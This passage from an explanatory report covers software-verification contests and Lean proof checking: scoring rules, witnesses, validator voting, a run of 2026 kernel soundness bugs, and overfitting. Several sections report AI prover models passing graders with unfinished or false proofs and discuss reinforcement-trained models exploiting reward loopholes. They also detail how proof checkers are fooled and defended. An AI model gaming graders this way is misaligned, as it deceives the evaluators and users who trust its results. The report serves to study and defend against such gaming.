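Requiring a witness raises the threshold slightly. If validators confirm only half of a verifier's correct proofs, each correct answer is worth 1 point on average instead of 2, and answering raises the expected score only if the verifier's chance of being right is above 97%. These figures hold only if developers want the highest expected score. A team that cares only about winning may still answer below the threshold if it expects to lose otherwise.

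### The penalties in 2026

The verifier CSeq scored −12,677 in C.Concurrency, the group of categories for programs with several threads. No other actively supported verifier scored as low in any of the main groups for C. The results from SV-COMP (2026) show that CSeq lost more than 4,000 points on each of three properties (data races, overflow and memory safety) but only 112 on a fourth, unreachability.

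False alarms explain most of CSeq's loss on overflow. Only eight of the 668 programs can overflow, so CSeq would have lost only 256 points by missing all of them. To score −4,144, it must also have reported overflows in at least 243 correct programs. The results do not show why. Lazy-CSeq, a related tool that no team supported in 2026, lost similar amounts on overflow and memory safety, which suggests a shared fault.

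A verifier can win despite penalties for a few errors. Beyer and Strejček list seven false alarms and three wrong proofs for UAutomizer, which won the overall ranking for C, while Goblint, which produced no wrong proofs, came fifth. In C.Concurrency, the verifier iekke took third place with 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs. About 2.4% of its answers were wrong, well below the roughly 6% at which answering no longer raises the expected score. Under SMT-COMP's rules, one error would have ranked it below every error-free rival in the division.

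### How large and small categories count

The organisers sort tasks into base categories and group these into meta categories, such as C.Concurrency. To stop the largest base categories from dominating, they divide each category's score by its number of tasks, add up the results and multiply by the average number of tasks per category. For k categories with scores s and task numbers n, the combined score is:

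(s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k

Suppose one category has 100 tasks and another has 900, an average of 500 tasks per category. Verifier A scores 100 points in the small category and 450 in the large one, and verifier B scores 50 and 600.

A: (100/100 + 450/900) × 500 = 750

B: (50/100 + 600/900) × 500 ≈ 583

B has more points in total, 650 to 550, but A wins because it did better in the small category.

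This weighting scales rewards and penalties within a category equally, so the 94% threshold stays the same. But an error loses more points in a smaller category. C.ReachSafety, the main group for unreachability, has 14 base categories, ranging from 49 tasks to 6,789. One false alarm subtracts about 335 points in the smallest and 2.4 in the largest.

In C.ReachSafety, Nacpa's unweighted scores in the 14 categories add up to −34,220, but its official weighted score was +5,959, ahead of Goblint's 4,664. It scored −40,158 in the largest category, Hardness, where all 6,789 programs are correct, so it must have raised at least 2,510 false alarms there. Nacpa could not win a medal, because it combines existing verifiers, but the same formula applies to every entrant. A contest meant to find reliable tools would need to report errors separately or set a limit on them.

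### What a witness contains

A violation witness describes a path to an error. For the program above, it could give n as 2 and the two inputs as 224 and 63, and a validator could follow those values. A witness may also leave values out and so describe many runs. According to Masaryk University's slides, such a witness is valid if at least one of those runs violates the property. A witness that gives only n = 2 is therefore also valid, but the validator has to find the two inputs itself.

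Input values alone do not always determine what a C program does. In a program from the slides, one function doubles a variable and another adds 1 to it. The C standard does not specify which function runs first in an expression such as `f1() + f2()`. After two such expressions, the variable can be 3, 4, 5 or 6.

A correctness witness contains invariants, conditions that hold every time execution reaches a certain point. Suppose that a programmer repairs the example by making `s` an ordinary 32-bit unsigned integer. The slides give this invariant for the start of the loop:

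```c
s <= i*255 && 0 <= i && i <= 255 && n <= 255
```

Each input adds at most 255 to `s`, and the loop runs at most 255 times, so `s` never exceeds 65,025 and can't wrap around. The program never calls `reach_error` because `s` is at least as large as `v`. The invariant doesn't include this fact, so the validator has to derive it.

Tools have exchanged witnesses in three versions of the format. Version 1.0, from 2015, describes paths through a graph of the program's possible steps. Different tools can translate the same C code into different graphs, so they may interpret a witness differently. *Software Verification Witnesses 2.0* (Ayaziová, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) also mentions large files and patchy tool support. It introduced a simpler format tied to positions in the source code. An example by Lingsch-Rosenfeld (2024) has three entries: x equals 1024 at line 3, the program does not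 take the branch at line 5, and the violation occurs at line 10.

Version 2.1 adds correctness witnesses for concurrent programs and for termination. In 2026, actively supported verifiers for C had to use version 2.0 or 2.1 for correctness witnesses. Version 1.0 was still the only choice for some errors, including data races, but the organisers plan to abandon it.

### Why a confirmed witness is weaker than a SAT proof

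A correctness witness can leave out nearly all of the argument, unlike a SAT proof, which reaches a contradiction in steps that a checker can test by fixed rules. The witness is valid if its invariants hold and the program satisfies the property, even if the invariants are irrelevant to it. For an unsigned integer `i`, a verifier could supply only `0 <= i`, which is always true, and leave the whole proof to the validator.

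Validators therefore need much of the same machinery as verifiers and can have the same kinds of bugs. Seven tools, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, entered the 2026 contest for C as both verifiers and validators. The best validators rarely confirmed a wrong witness. UAutomizer, which came first overall for correctness witnesses, solved 74,061 validation tasks and confirmed a wrong witness 11 times.

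Other validators were much less reliable. On one set of 4,859 correctness witnesses, the validator version of Mopsa scored −74,381, according to the validation results from SV-COMP (2026). It would have lost only 38,872 points by rejecting every correct witness in the set, so it must have confirmed more than 400 witnesses that the organisers counted as wrong. A single wrong confirmation can satisfy the witness requirement, because a verifier needs only one validator to confirm its witness, whatever the others report.

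A mistaken confirmation can give points to a verifier that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. A wrong verdict still counts as wrong even if it is confirmed, because the organisers compare it with the expected verdict.

More often, the opposite happens, and validators fail to confirm correct answers. In C.ReachSafety, the verifier ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers, but 2,456 of them, about a quarter, earned no points because they lacked a confirmed witness. Some of these witnesses may have been poor, and validators may have run out of time to check good ones.

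### Where "True" needs no witness

The exceptions in the table of properties cover 7,514 of the 24,567 C tasks whose expected verdict is True, or about 31%. On these tasks, a verifier earns 2 points for answering True, without any evidence that it has found a proof. They include all the correct programs in the memory-safety categories, although memory safety is the property that matters most when moving from C to Rust.

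This creates a weakness where nearly all the programs are correct. Of the 668 overflow tasks for concurrent programs, 660 have the expected verdict True. A program that printed "True" every time without reading the code would score:

660 × 2 − 8 × 32 = 1,064

Only iekke, with 1,158 points, and Deagle, with 1,150, scored higher in that category in 2026. The guess gains points overall because it is right 98.8% of the time, above the 94% threshold. It would not win a medal, because the organisers award medals only for meta categories. But a penalty that deters guessing when correct and faulty programs are evenly mixed can fail when most are of one kind. Organisers can prevent this by balancing the tasks, raising the penalty or requiring a witness.

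The gap is getting smaller. In 2026, validators checked version 2.1 witnesses for concurrent programs and termination, but the results did not affect the verifiers' scores. SV-COMP plans to require this validation from 2027 for termination, and for overflow and unreachability in concurrent programs. Its announcement does not cover correctness witnesses for memory safety.

### Validators vote on each other's work

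Validators also compete for medals. A validator of correctness witnesses earns 2 points for confirming a good witness and loses 32 for confirming a bad one. It earns 1 point for refuting a bad witness and loses 16 for refuting a good one. Good and bad witnesses carry equal weight in each category, so a validator cannot do well by confirming everything.

To award these points, the organisers have to know which witnesses are good. They already know this for 135 handcrafted witnesses, and any witness that came with a wrong verdict must be bad. The validators vote on the rest. At least two must reach a decision, and at least 75% of those that do must agree, or the witness does not count. If only two or three reach a decision, they must therefore all agree.

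Beyer and Strejček report that the validation track covered 229,118 witnesses from verifiers for C. The results tables give 219,118, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The tables list another 128,055 witnesses as void, which is more than a third of the total. These witnesses may often be void because too few validators reached a decision, not because validators disagreed. As a result, a validator gets no credit for checking a difficult witness that no other validator can decide.

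As in SMT-COMP, a vote is weak evidence if the voters share code. In the 2026 trial for correctness witnesses of concurrent programs, UGemCutter scored all 7,308 available points, UAutomizer 7,291 and Goblint 764. The other two validators scored nothing. UGemCutter and UAutomizer must therefore have decided the vote together on most of these witnesses. Ultimate's *Awards* lists both as members of the same family of tools. If they share a bug, they can win the vote with the same wrong verdict and both receive full marks. If someone notices the mistake, developers can challenge the result, and the organisers remove the witness if the community agrees.

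### Where the expected verdicts come from

Verifiers' scores depend on the expected verdicts, which people supply. Anyone can contribute a task to SV-COMP's public repository. The organisers avoid tasks that developers have not seen in advance, because the C standard can be read in different ways and everyone has to agree on what each task means. The properties can also be ambiguous. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that the organisers had to reword the definition of tracked memory for this reason.

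After the final runs, developers inspect the results and can challenge a verdict. If the organisers change a task at this stage, they exclude it from the scores. In 2026 they excluded 121 C tasks.

A violation witness can be strong evidence in a dispute over an expected verdict. In SV-Benchmarks' *Fix expected result for weaver benchmarks*, a contributor proposed changing several expected verdicts after Deagle had found errors in programs that the repository listed as correct. The contributor attached Deagle's witnesses, which a separate tool, Dartagnan, had confirmed, and a command for repeating the check. It is harder to show that a program listed as faulty is correct, because this takes a proof about every run.

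The penalties encourage developers to report mistakes in the expected verdicts, since a verifier that answers correctly when the expected verdict is wrong loses 16 or 32 points. Developers whose tools match the wrong verdict have no such reason to investigate. If every verifier matches the wrong verdict or answers Unknown, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

New software usually has no expected verdicts. To apply SV-COMP's penalties to such code, *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) treated the answers of one tool, BTC EmbeddedValidator, as correct. This gave 143 tasks to score, although the researchers warned that some of the tool's answers might be wrong. In two cases, the verifier CBMC reported an error at depth two, where BTC EmbeddedValidator had reported a proof up to depth ten. CBMC lost 16 points each time, whether or not the error was real.

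## How have proof checkers and scoring rules been fooled?

SV-COMP's organisers supply expected verdicts because a verifier's "True" is weak evidence. In a contest built on a proof assistant such as Lean, entrants submit complete proofs and a small kernel checks every step, so organisers shouldn't need to supply verdicts. In July 2026, however, Lean accepted a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture that did not disprove it.

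A worthless proof can score in four ways. The kernel may have a bug that lets a false theorem through. The software around the kernel may supply a false fact. A grading script may count an unfinished proof. Or the proof may be valid, but for a statement that doesn't mean what the organisers intended. In a discussion of bounties for proofs, Rute and Hernández (2025), two Lean users, touched on the difference between tricking Lean into accepting a contradiction and proving the wrong statement. Better software can prevent the tricks, but it can't determine whether a statement matches the organisers' intent.

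### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it will accept a proof of any statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's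 report and released a patched version the same day.

The bug affected definitions in which one data type is nested inside another. The kernel replaced the nested part with a simplified copy and checked only the copy. Anything the simplification dropped went unchecked, so it could be nonsense. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates the code for the kernel, also checks the missing part. Kumar's file used a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. Metaprograms are a normal part of Lean, and users write them to automate proofs.

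Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs and passed a week-old version of Nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda.

This limits how much a second checker adds. If two checkers failed independently and at random, each on one proof in a thousand, both would fail on only one in a million. But an attacker doesn't depend on chance and needs only one usable bug in each checker. A public bug report can provide one until users install the fix.

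A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the official method for this part. The bug is now a standard test for Lean checkers. According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 programs reject the bad file. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program whose name suggests it only reads the file. Several of the 15 have names that suggest they derive from Nanoda, so probably fewer than 15 are independent.

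### Eight soundness fixes in a month

Before 2026, Lean's kernel had a good record. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, called such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs, including one in the system that combines files and one in the runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs run on.

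Their release notes often mention Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who might cheat. Comparator checks that a submission proves the organisers' statement and uses only permitted axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. It also keeps the submission's metaprograms away from the kernel that does the final check. Lean (2026) said in its notes on the first fix that this separation was enough to stop the attack, but acknowledged six days later that it was not enough for the Collatz bug.

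| Release in 2026 | Fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel accepted a definition containing undefined variables | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped part of a nested type | An up-to-date Nanoda, but not Comparator alone |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A flaw in the system that combines files | Comparator |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A user's name could clash with one that the kernel creates | Comparator |
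| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some types as propositions | An external checker such as Nanoda, but not Comparator alone |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The answer to an equality test depended on earlier tests | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel gave an answer about a malformed expression instead of rejecting it | Probably lean4lean, but not Nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

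The August entries come from two further sets of Lean notes. The first marks the bugs that affected Comparator's users, and the second records how other checkers handled the known exploits. No single checker in the table would have stopped all eight. The second set also describes a problem in GMP, a large third-party library that the small kernel relies on for arithmetic on very big numbers. Older versions of GMP could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and some official releases had included one of those versions.

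AI helped find at least five of the eight bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kumar's proof was AI-assisted. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, which were found with help from the company's internal models, according to Lean. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from one of them. The sudden run of bugs therefore probably reflects a more thorough search, not a decline in kernel quality. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle among many others, and *Lean4Lean* says that periodic reports of such bugs in Rocq were one reason for giving Lean a simpler kernel.

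### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean can also accept a false theorem when its kernel works as designed. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel can carry out step by step. The `native_decide` command is faster because it compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. The kernel doesn't check that answer, so the proof also relies on the compiler being correct. Lean records this reliance as an axiom that the theorem depends on.

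In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used Lean's `native_decide` command to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's researchers were testing GPT-5.6 on code review when they found a mismatch between two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean uses the function's logical definition in proofs and its compiled version to run programs. In one extreme case, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. With `native_decide`, both answers became theorems, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

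The screen showed the usual marks of a correct proof, but the list of axioms, which Lean prints on request, included the extra axiom for `native_decide`. A grader that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

Checking that a proof lists only standard axioms is not enough either. In January, Hanson (2026) had posted another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used a metaprogram to send the kernel a malformed definition. The proof listed only one axiom, a standard one, and passed SafeVerify, an open-source tool with much the same purpose as Comparator. Hanson was unsure whether to call this a soundness bug, because the proof tampered with Lean from the inside, but a prize organiser would have had the same problem either way.

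### Unfinished proofs that scored

Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof while they work on the rest. The placeholder is the word `sorry`, as in this complete but useless entry:

```lean
theorem fermat : FermatLastTheorem := by sorry
```

Lean compiles this line with a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom that can stand in for any missing proof. A simple grading script compiles each entry and searches its text for the word `sorry`.

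That search failed because of a bug in another command, `apply?`, which looks through Lean's library for facts that might finish a proof. In versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without the word `sorry` in the text or the usual warning. Lean then reported success, although the kernel had not checked a complete proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces to this bug at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from a university mathematics contest.

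Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled in their tests. They had to remove four supposed successes when the smaller DeepSeek model had 32 attempts at each PutnamBench problem, and eight when it had 128. With a search method that broke problems into smaller steps, they removed 11 and 19. They do not attribute the difference to the search method. All the removed proofs had passed both the compiler and the check for `sorry`.

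DeepSeek's developers had reported the problem themselves. They train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when the grader accepts its proof, so an error in the grader can teach the model to produce fake proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. One bug and one family of models are too little evidence for such a general rule, but an organiser would be wise to assume it holds.

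### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel has no way of knowing what a statement is supposed to mean. Suppose that a programmer wants to prove that an account can never be overdrawn and states this in Lean as:

balance − payment ≥ 0

If both amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the statement is true for every payment. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that overdrafts are impossible. This subtraction rule can also make a sensible statement false. For ordinary numbers, a − b + b always equals a, but with Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 + 3 is 3.

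Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in five widely used sets of Lean problems, whose 13 versions contain about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example about a subtraction that might produce the wrong result, and the same defect can appear in several versions. But Lean could certify the defect in 398 findings, about 8%. Some statements had counterexamples, and others had conditions that nothing could satisfy.

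A statement with impossible conditions is true but empty, like "every four-sided triangle is red". CombiBench, a set of problems about counting and arrangements, had one about the shortest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. This requirement covered 0, but every sequence repeats when shifted by 0 places. The conditions contradicted each other, so an AI system could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

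Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One in ProverBench, another of the five sets, concerns the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u standing for y − 2x, it gives the solutions as:

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

When x = 1 and y = 4, which satisfy the equation, u is 2 and the left side is about 4.5, but the powers on the right are 1, 3.7, 13.9 and so on. The correct left side is u + x√3, which equals 2 + √3 here. The formal version also doesn't define u.

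Defects like these can raise an entrant's score, because an empty statement is trivial to prove, or lower it, because a false statement can't be proved unless the checker is faulty. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise statistical theory, had three false statements that the AI failed to catch in several rounds of review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The repeated failures were at least a sign of a problem, but there is no such sign when a statement is too weak, because the proof succeeds.

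Proofs about software have the same limit. In April 2026, Gopinathan, who later identified the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. *log who watches the watchers* describes faults in parts of lean-zip that the proofs did not cover. Judging whether a specification covers enough is a separate problem, which VerifyThis leaves to human judges.

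### How OEIS Open grades a proof

Careful graders combine several defences. One example is OEIS Open, a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. An AI model scores a point by proving either a conjecture or its negation. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) divides the work among three containers, which are isolated software environments without network access.

The model works in the first container, where it can run any command. Only the text of its proof leaves that container, so the model gains nothing by altering its copy of Lean. The second container compiles the proof with a clean copy of Lean. Lean files can run programs during compilation, but programs run here can't reach the software that decides the result. The third container holds the organisers' own copy of the conjecture and runs SafeVerify, an open-source tool with much the same purpose as Comparator.

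SafeVerify first checks that the submission proves exactly the organisers' statement and hasn't changed any definition the statement depends on. Otherwise, a model could redefine "prime" to mean "even". It then checks that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`, `native_decide` and any axioms the model has added. Finally, it replays every part of the proof through a fresh kernel, in case a metaprogram got an invalid proof past the first one.

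These steps would have stopped the `apply?` proofs and Trail of Bits' false proof. They probably would not have stopped the Collatz proof, because the fresh kernel has the same bugs as the original. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) ran a similar proof of 0 = 1 through Lean's own replay tool, which accepted it. Adamczewski lists the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers as the parts users still have to trust.

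Users must also trust the 492 statements, which an AI agent wrote. Human reviewers found no mistakes in the 44 that an earlier system had solved, but Adamczewski thinks at least some of the others are probably wrong. Errors may not matter much for comparing models, because all of them are tested on the same statements, but they would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to use the theorems.

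As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8, which had solved 147 conjectures according to SafeVerify. Comparator rejected the proofs for five of these, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The score fell to 144. This small difference came entirely from the choice of grader, and it could have changed the order of two entrants separated by three points.

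### What each defence leaves trusted

| Defence | What it prevents | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted axioms | Gaps, invented axioms and answers from compiled code | The kernel and the program that lists the axioms |
| Comparison with the organisers' statement | Proofs of something else | The statement itself |
| Replay in a fresh kernel | Definitions that bypassed the kernel | The same kernel's code |
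| Independent checker | A bug in only one checker | That no proof exploits a bug in each |
| Verified checker | Programming mistakes in the checker | The definition of a valid proof, the tool that verified the checker, and the hardware |
| Isolation | Tampering with the grader | The software that keeps the containers apart |

Verified checkers offer the strongest protection against kernel bugs. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a proof assistant with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid theorems. Like that of the verified SAT checkers, its guarantee extends to the machine code. However, Candle uses a simpler logic than Lean's and can't check Lean proofs directly. The lean4lean project is working towards a verified checker for Lean, but its unfinished parts include nested types, where the Collatz bug occurred. Its proof is also being written in Lean, so it depends on the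 system whose checker it is meant to verify.

The trusted base for a proof about software includes a description of the machine. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in the proof assistant Rocq. They did not need to read the agents' proofs, but they had to trust Rocq's checker and a model of the processor, memory and connected devices. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing processor model they built on. If a bug in the model goes unnoticed, the proof applies to a machine that differs from the real one.

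### Does automated checking only move the problem?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have criticised formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe proofs through discussion and criticism. They returned to the subject after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of them with Lean proofs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a machine-checked proof still requires trust, because someone has to check the definitions and the checker is itself software that depends on a compiler and an operating system. It also warns that one false result in a shared library could support any number of later theorems, and that the volume of AI-written proofs ensures that most flaws go unnoticed.

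The defects in Lean benchmarks support their point about definitions, but their account of the checkers is less accurate. They include the AI model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust, although the kernel checks the finished proof without using that reasoning. They also attribute Nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean, but the developers found two unrelated bugs. The criticism fits lean4lean better, because lean4lean had copied the faulty method.

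Once the developers fix a bug in a kernel, anyone can recheck old machine-checked proofs, and those that relied on the bug will fail. DeMillo and Lipton pass over this advantage. Brossard recommends rechecking proofs this way for security work. The Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use to certify secure products, requires formal methods at its highest levels. If a certificate depended on proofs in Lean, someone would have to recheck them with the repaired kernel.

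Defenders of Lean can also point to the developers' open and quick response. The developers published accounts of the bugs, and the Collatz bug is listed in the CVE catalogue of security flaws, in VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). After Trail of Bits reported its bug, the developers merged a fix for the memory problem in about three hours and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

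These times start when someone reports a bug, so they don't include how long it went unnoticed. According to Brossard, the Collatz bug was in every earlier version of Lean 4, whose first stable release was in September 2023, so it lasted almost three years. The people behind the known cases also wanted others to see what they had done, while an entrant who could win money with a false proof would have good reason to hide the trick. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

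Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes such a proof of a significant result, it passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a misleading statement or a bug in Lean. Both specialists expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs.

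The person betting that experts will be fooled argues that AI companies now reward models for passing Lean's checks and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. The other, who reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, thinks exploits are fragile and experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, Lean immediately rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. But this reviewer still worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, which was announced before Trail of Bits published its joke version, has 13 million lines.

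## Do entrants overfit to the benchmarks?

A solver tuned closely to a contest's tasks may do much worse on others, a problem known as overfitting. Its score can be misleading even if all its answers are correct, so certificates, which expose only wrong answers, can't reveal the problem. The best experiments so far suggest that tuned SAT solvers keep most of their advantage on new formulas from a familiar source but often lose it in real applications.

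Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) took tuning to an extreme in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. They had AI agents write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin. One solver handles formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It detects the board in the clauses and proves that the rooks need more rows than the board has. Verified checkers accept such proofs, but most of the 189 solvers stop immediately without solving formulas from other families.

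### How developers tune a solver

The simplest way to overfit is parameter search. A solver has many settings, such as how often it restarts its search, and a developer can try hundreds of combinations on last year's formulas. Suppose 100 combinations are equally good on average, but by luck each solves between 290 and 310 of last year's 400 formulas. The developer will choose one that solved 310, which will probably solve only about 300 of the next 400.

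A solver can also detect that a task belongs to a certain family and switch to a method that suits it. This is good engineering if the method exploits real structure, such as equations that Gaussian elimination solves quickly, but it is cheating if the solver detects a particular file and returns a stored answer. Winterer and colleagues forbid SMT-COMP entrants to identify tasks by how the files are written, and they scramble the files slightly to make this harder.

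Shuffling a formula, by renaming its variables and reordering its clauses, does not hide its underlying structure. Green and colleagues' specialists did well on many families that contained shuffled formulas. In one graph-colouring family, however, the only shuffled formula was in the test set, so the agent never saw it. The specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the best ordinary solver on that family, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded. Testing a solver on shuffled copies is therefore an easy way to find out whether it depends on superficial details.

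Finally, developers can add special rules that help with one family of benchmarks and do little harm elsewhere. Each rule may be useful, but a large collection can end up tailored to the benchmark set. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), on AI-written solvers for a related optimisation problem, warns of code that "merely works on the available benchmarks".

### Portfolio solvers

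A developer can also win by choosing well among existing solvers. The best-known system of this kind is SATzilla, which Lin Xu and colleagues described in 2008. Its developers timed several solvers on a large set of formulas. They then trained a model to predict each solver's time from features of the formula, such as the number of clauses and how the variables are connected. For a new formula, SATzilla measures these features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

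Suppose that a contest has 50 formulas about circuits and 50 about timetables, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Solver A solves each circuit formula in 100 seconds and no timetables, and solver B does the reverse. Under the SAT Competition's PAR-2 rule, each unsolved formula counts as 10,000 seconds, so either solver alone averages:

(50 × 100 + 50 × 10,000) / 100 = 5,050

A portfolio that always picks the right solver averages 100 seconds, plus the time it takes to measure the features. If it picks correctly 90% of the time, it averages:

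0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090

Now suppose someone writes a new solver, C, which solves 70 of the 100 formulas in 100 seconds each. Its average is 3,070, much better than A's or B's, but C still loses to a portfolio that contains no new solving method.

The portfolio is the best choice for users here. It also shows that A and B are both valuable, which a ranking of single solvers can hide. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) gives a real example from 2025. Sat4j CP came last among the general-purpose solvers in the decision track but solved nine problems that neither of the two most useful solvers could.

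The objection is that the portfolio's developers take the prize for work done mostly by the developers of A and B, while C's developer gets little reward for a new idea. A model trained on the contest's families may also choose badly on unfamiliar families.

Combining tools does not guarantee a good result. In SV-COMP 2026, Nacpa, which combines existing verifiers, scored lower than the single verifier CPAchecker in all six main groups for C.

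### Rules on combined and modified solvers

Organisers usually let such entries run but limit what they can win. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for example, ranks pure portfolios separately. The table compares its rule with SMT-COMP's and with those in Beyer and Strejček's report.

| Contest | Type of entry | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | Meta verifier: combines at least two existing components, and every result could have come from one of them alone | Results published but not ranked |
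| SMT-COMP | Portfolio: runs two or more SMT solvers on the same problem | Parallel track only |
| SMT-COMP | Wrapper: passes different subtasks to other SMT solvers | Allowed, but the subtasks must belong to a simpler class than the original problem |
| SMT-COMP | Derived solver: extends another group's solver | Must be clearly better than the original to win |
| Pseudo-Boolean Competition | Pure portfolio: only calls other solvers | Ranked separately, with its components named |

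The definition that the SV-COMP community approved in 2023 allows tools to combine many methods of their own. For example, CPAchecker uses most of the 24 techniques that Beyer and Strejček list but counts as an ordinary verifier.

SMT-COMP tightened its rules on derived solvers in 2026. Their developers must now submit the source code so that others can use the improvements. A derived solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original solver's. For example, if the original averages 1,000 seconds, the derived solver must average 900 or less. Winterer and colleagues argue that the original solver deserves the credit when the improvement is smaller.

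Such a rule could have mattered in the SAT Competition, where the top three solvers in the 2025 Main track all have "Kissat" in their names. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, beat second-placed Kissat-public by 6.5%, according to Codel and colleagues' figures. If Kissat-public had been its base solver, AE-Kissat-MAB would not have won under SMT-COMP's rule.

The SAT Competition also restricts portfolios. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI experiment at NVIDIA that barred them to meet the competition's requirements for sequential solvers. But AI makes it harder to say what counts as a portfolio. Green and colleagues built a general-purpose solver from more than 100 of their early specialist solvers, and it won the "SAT track" in 2026. This probably means the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since they name another solver as the overall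 winner. The team's own AI agents had written the specialists, so combining them did not take credit from other entrants. Overfitting is still a concern, because the specialists were developed on benchmark families from the competition's own archive.

### Choosing the tasks

New tasks are the most direct protection against overfitting, but organisers depend on people to supply them. The SAT Competition asks participants to submit their own. Of the 400 formulas in 2025, 184 were new, 116 were older submissions that the organisers had not used before, and 100 came from an earlier Anniversary track.

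Participants may submit formulas that suit their own solvers, so the organisers use at most 20 from each. If one solver answers a formula instantly and another fails, the gap between their average PAR-2 scores grows by 10,000/400, or 25 seconds. Twenty such formulas could still add 500 seconds, more than the 159 seconds by which the 2025 winner led the second-placed solver. Many participants submit formulas, so some of these advantages cancel out.

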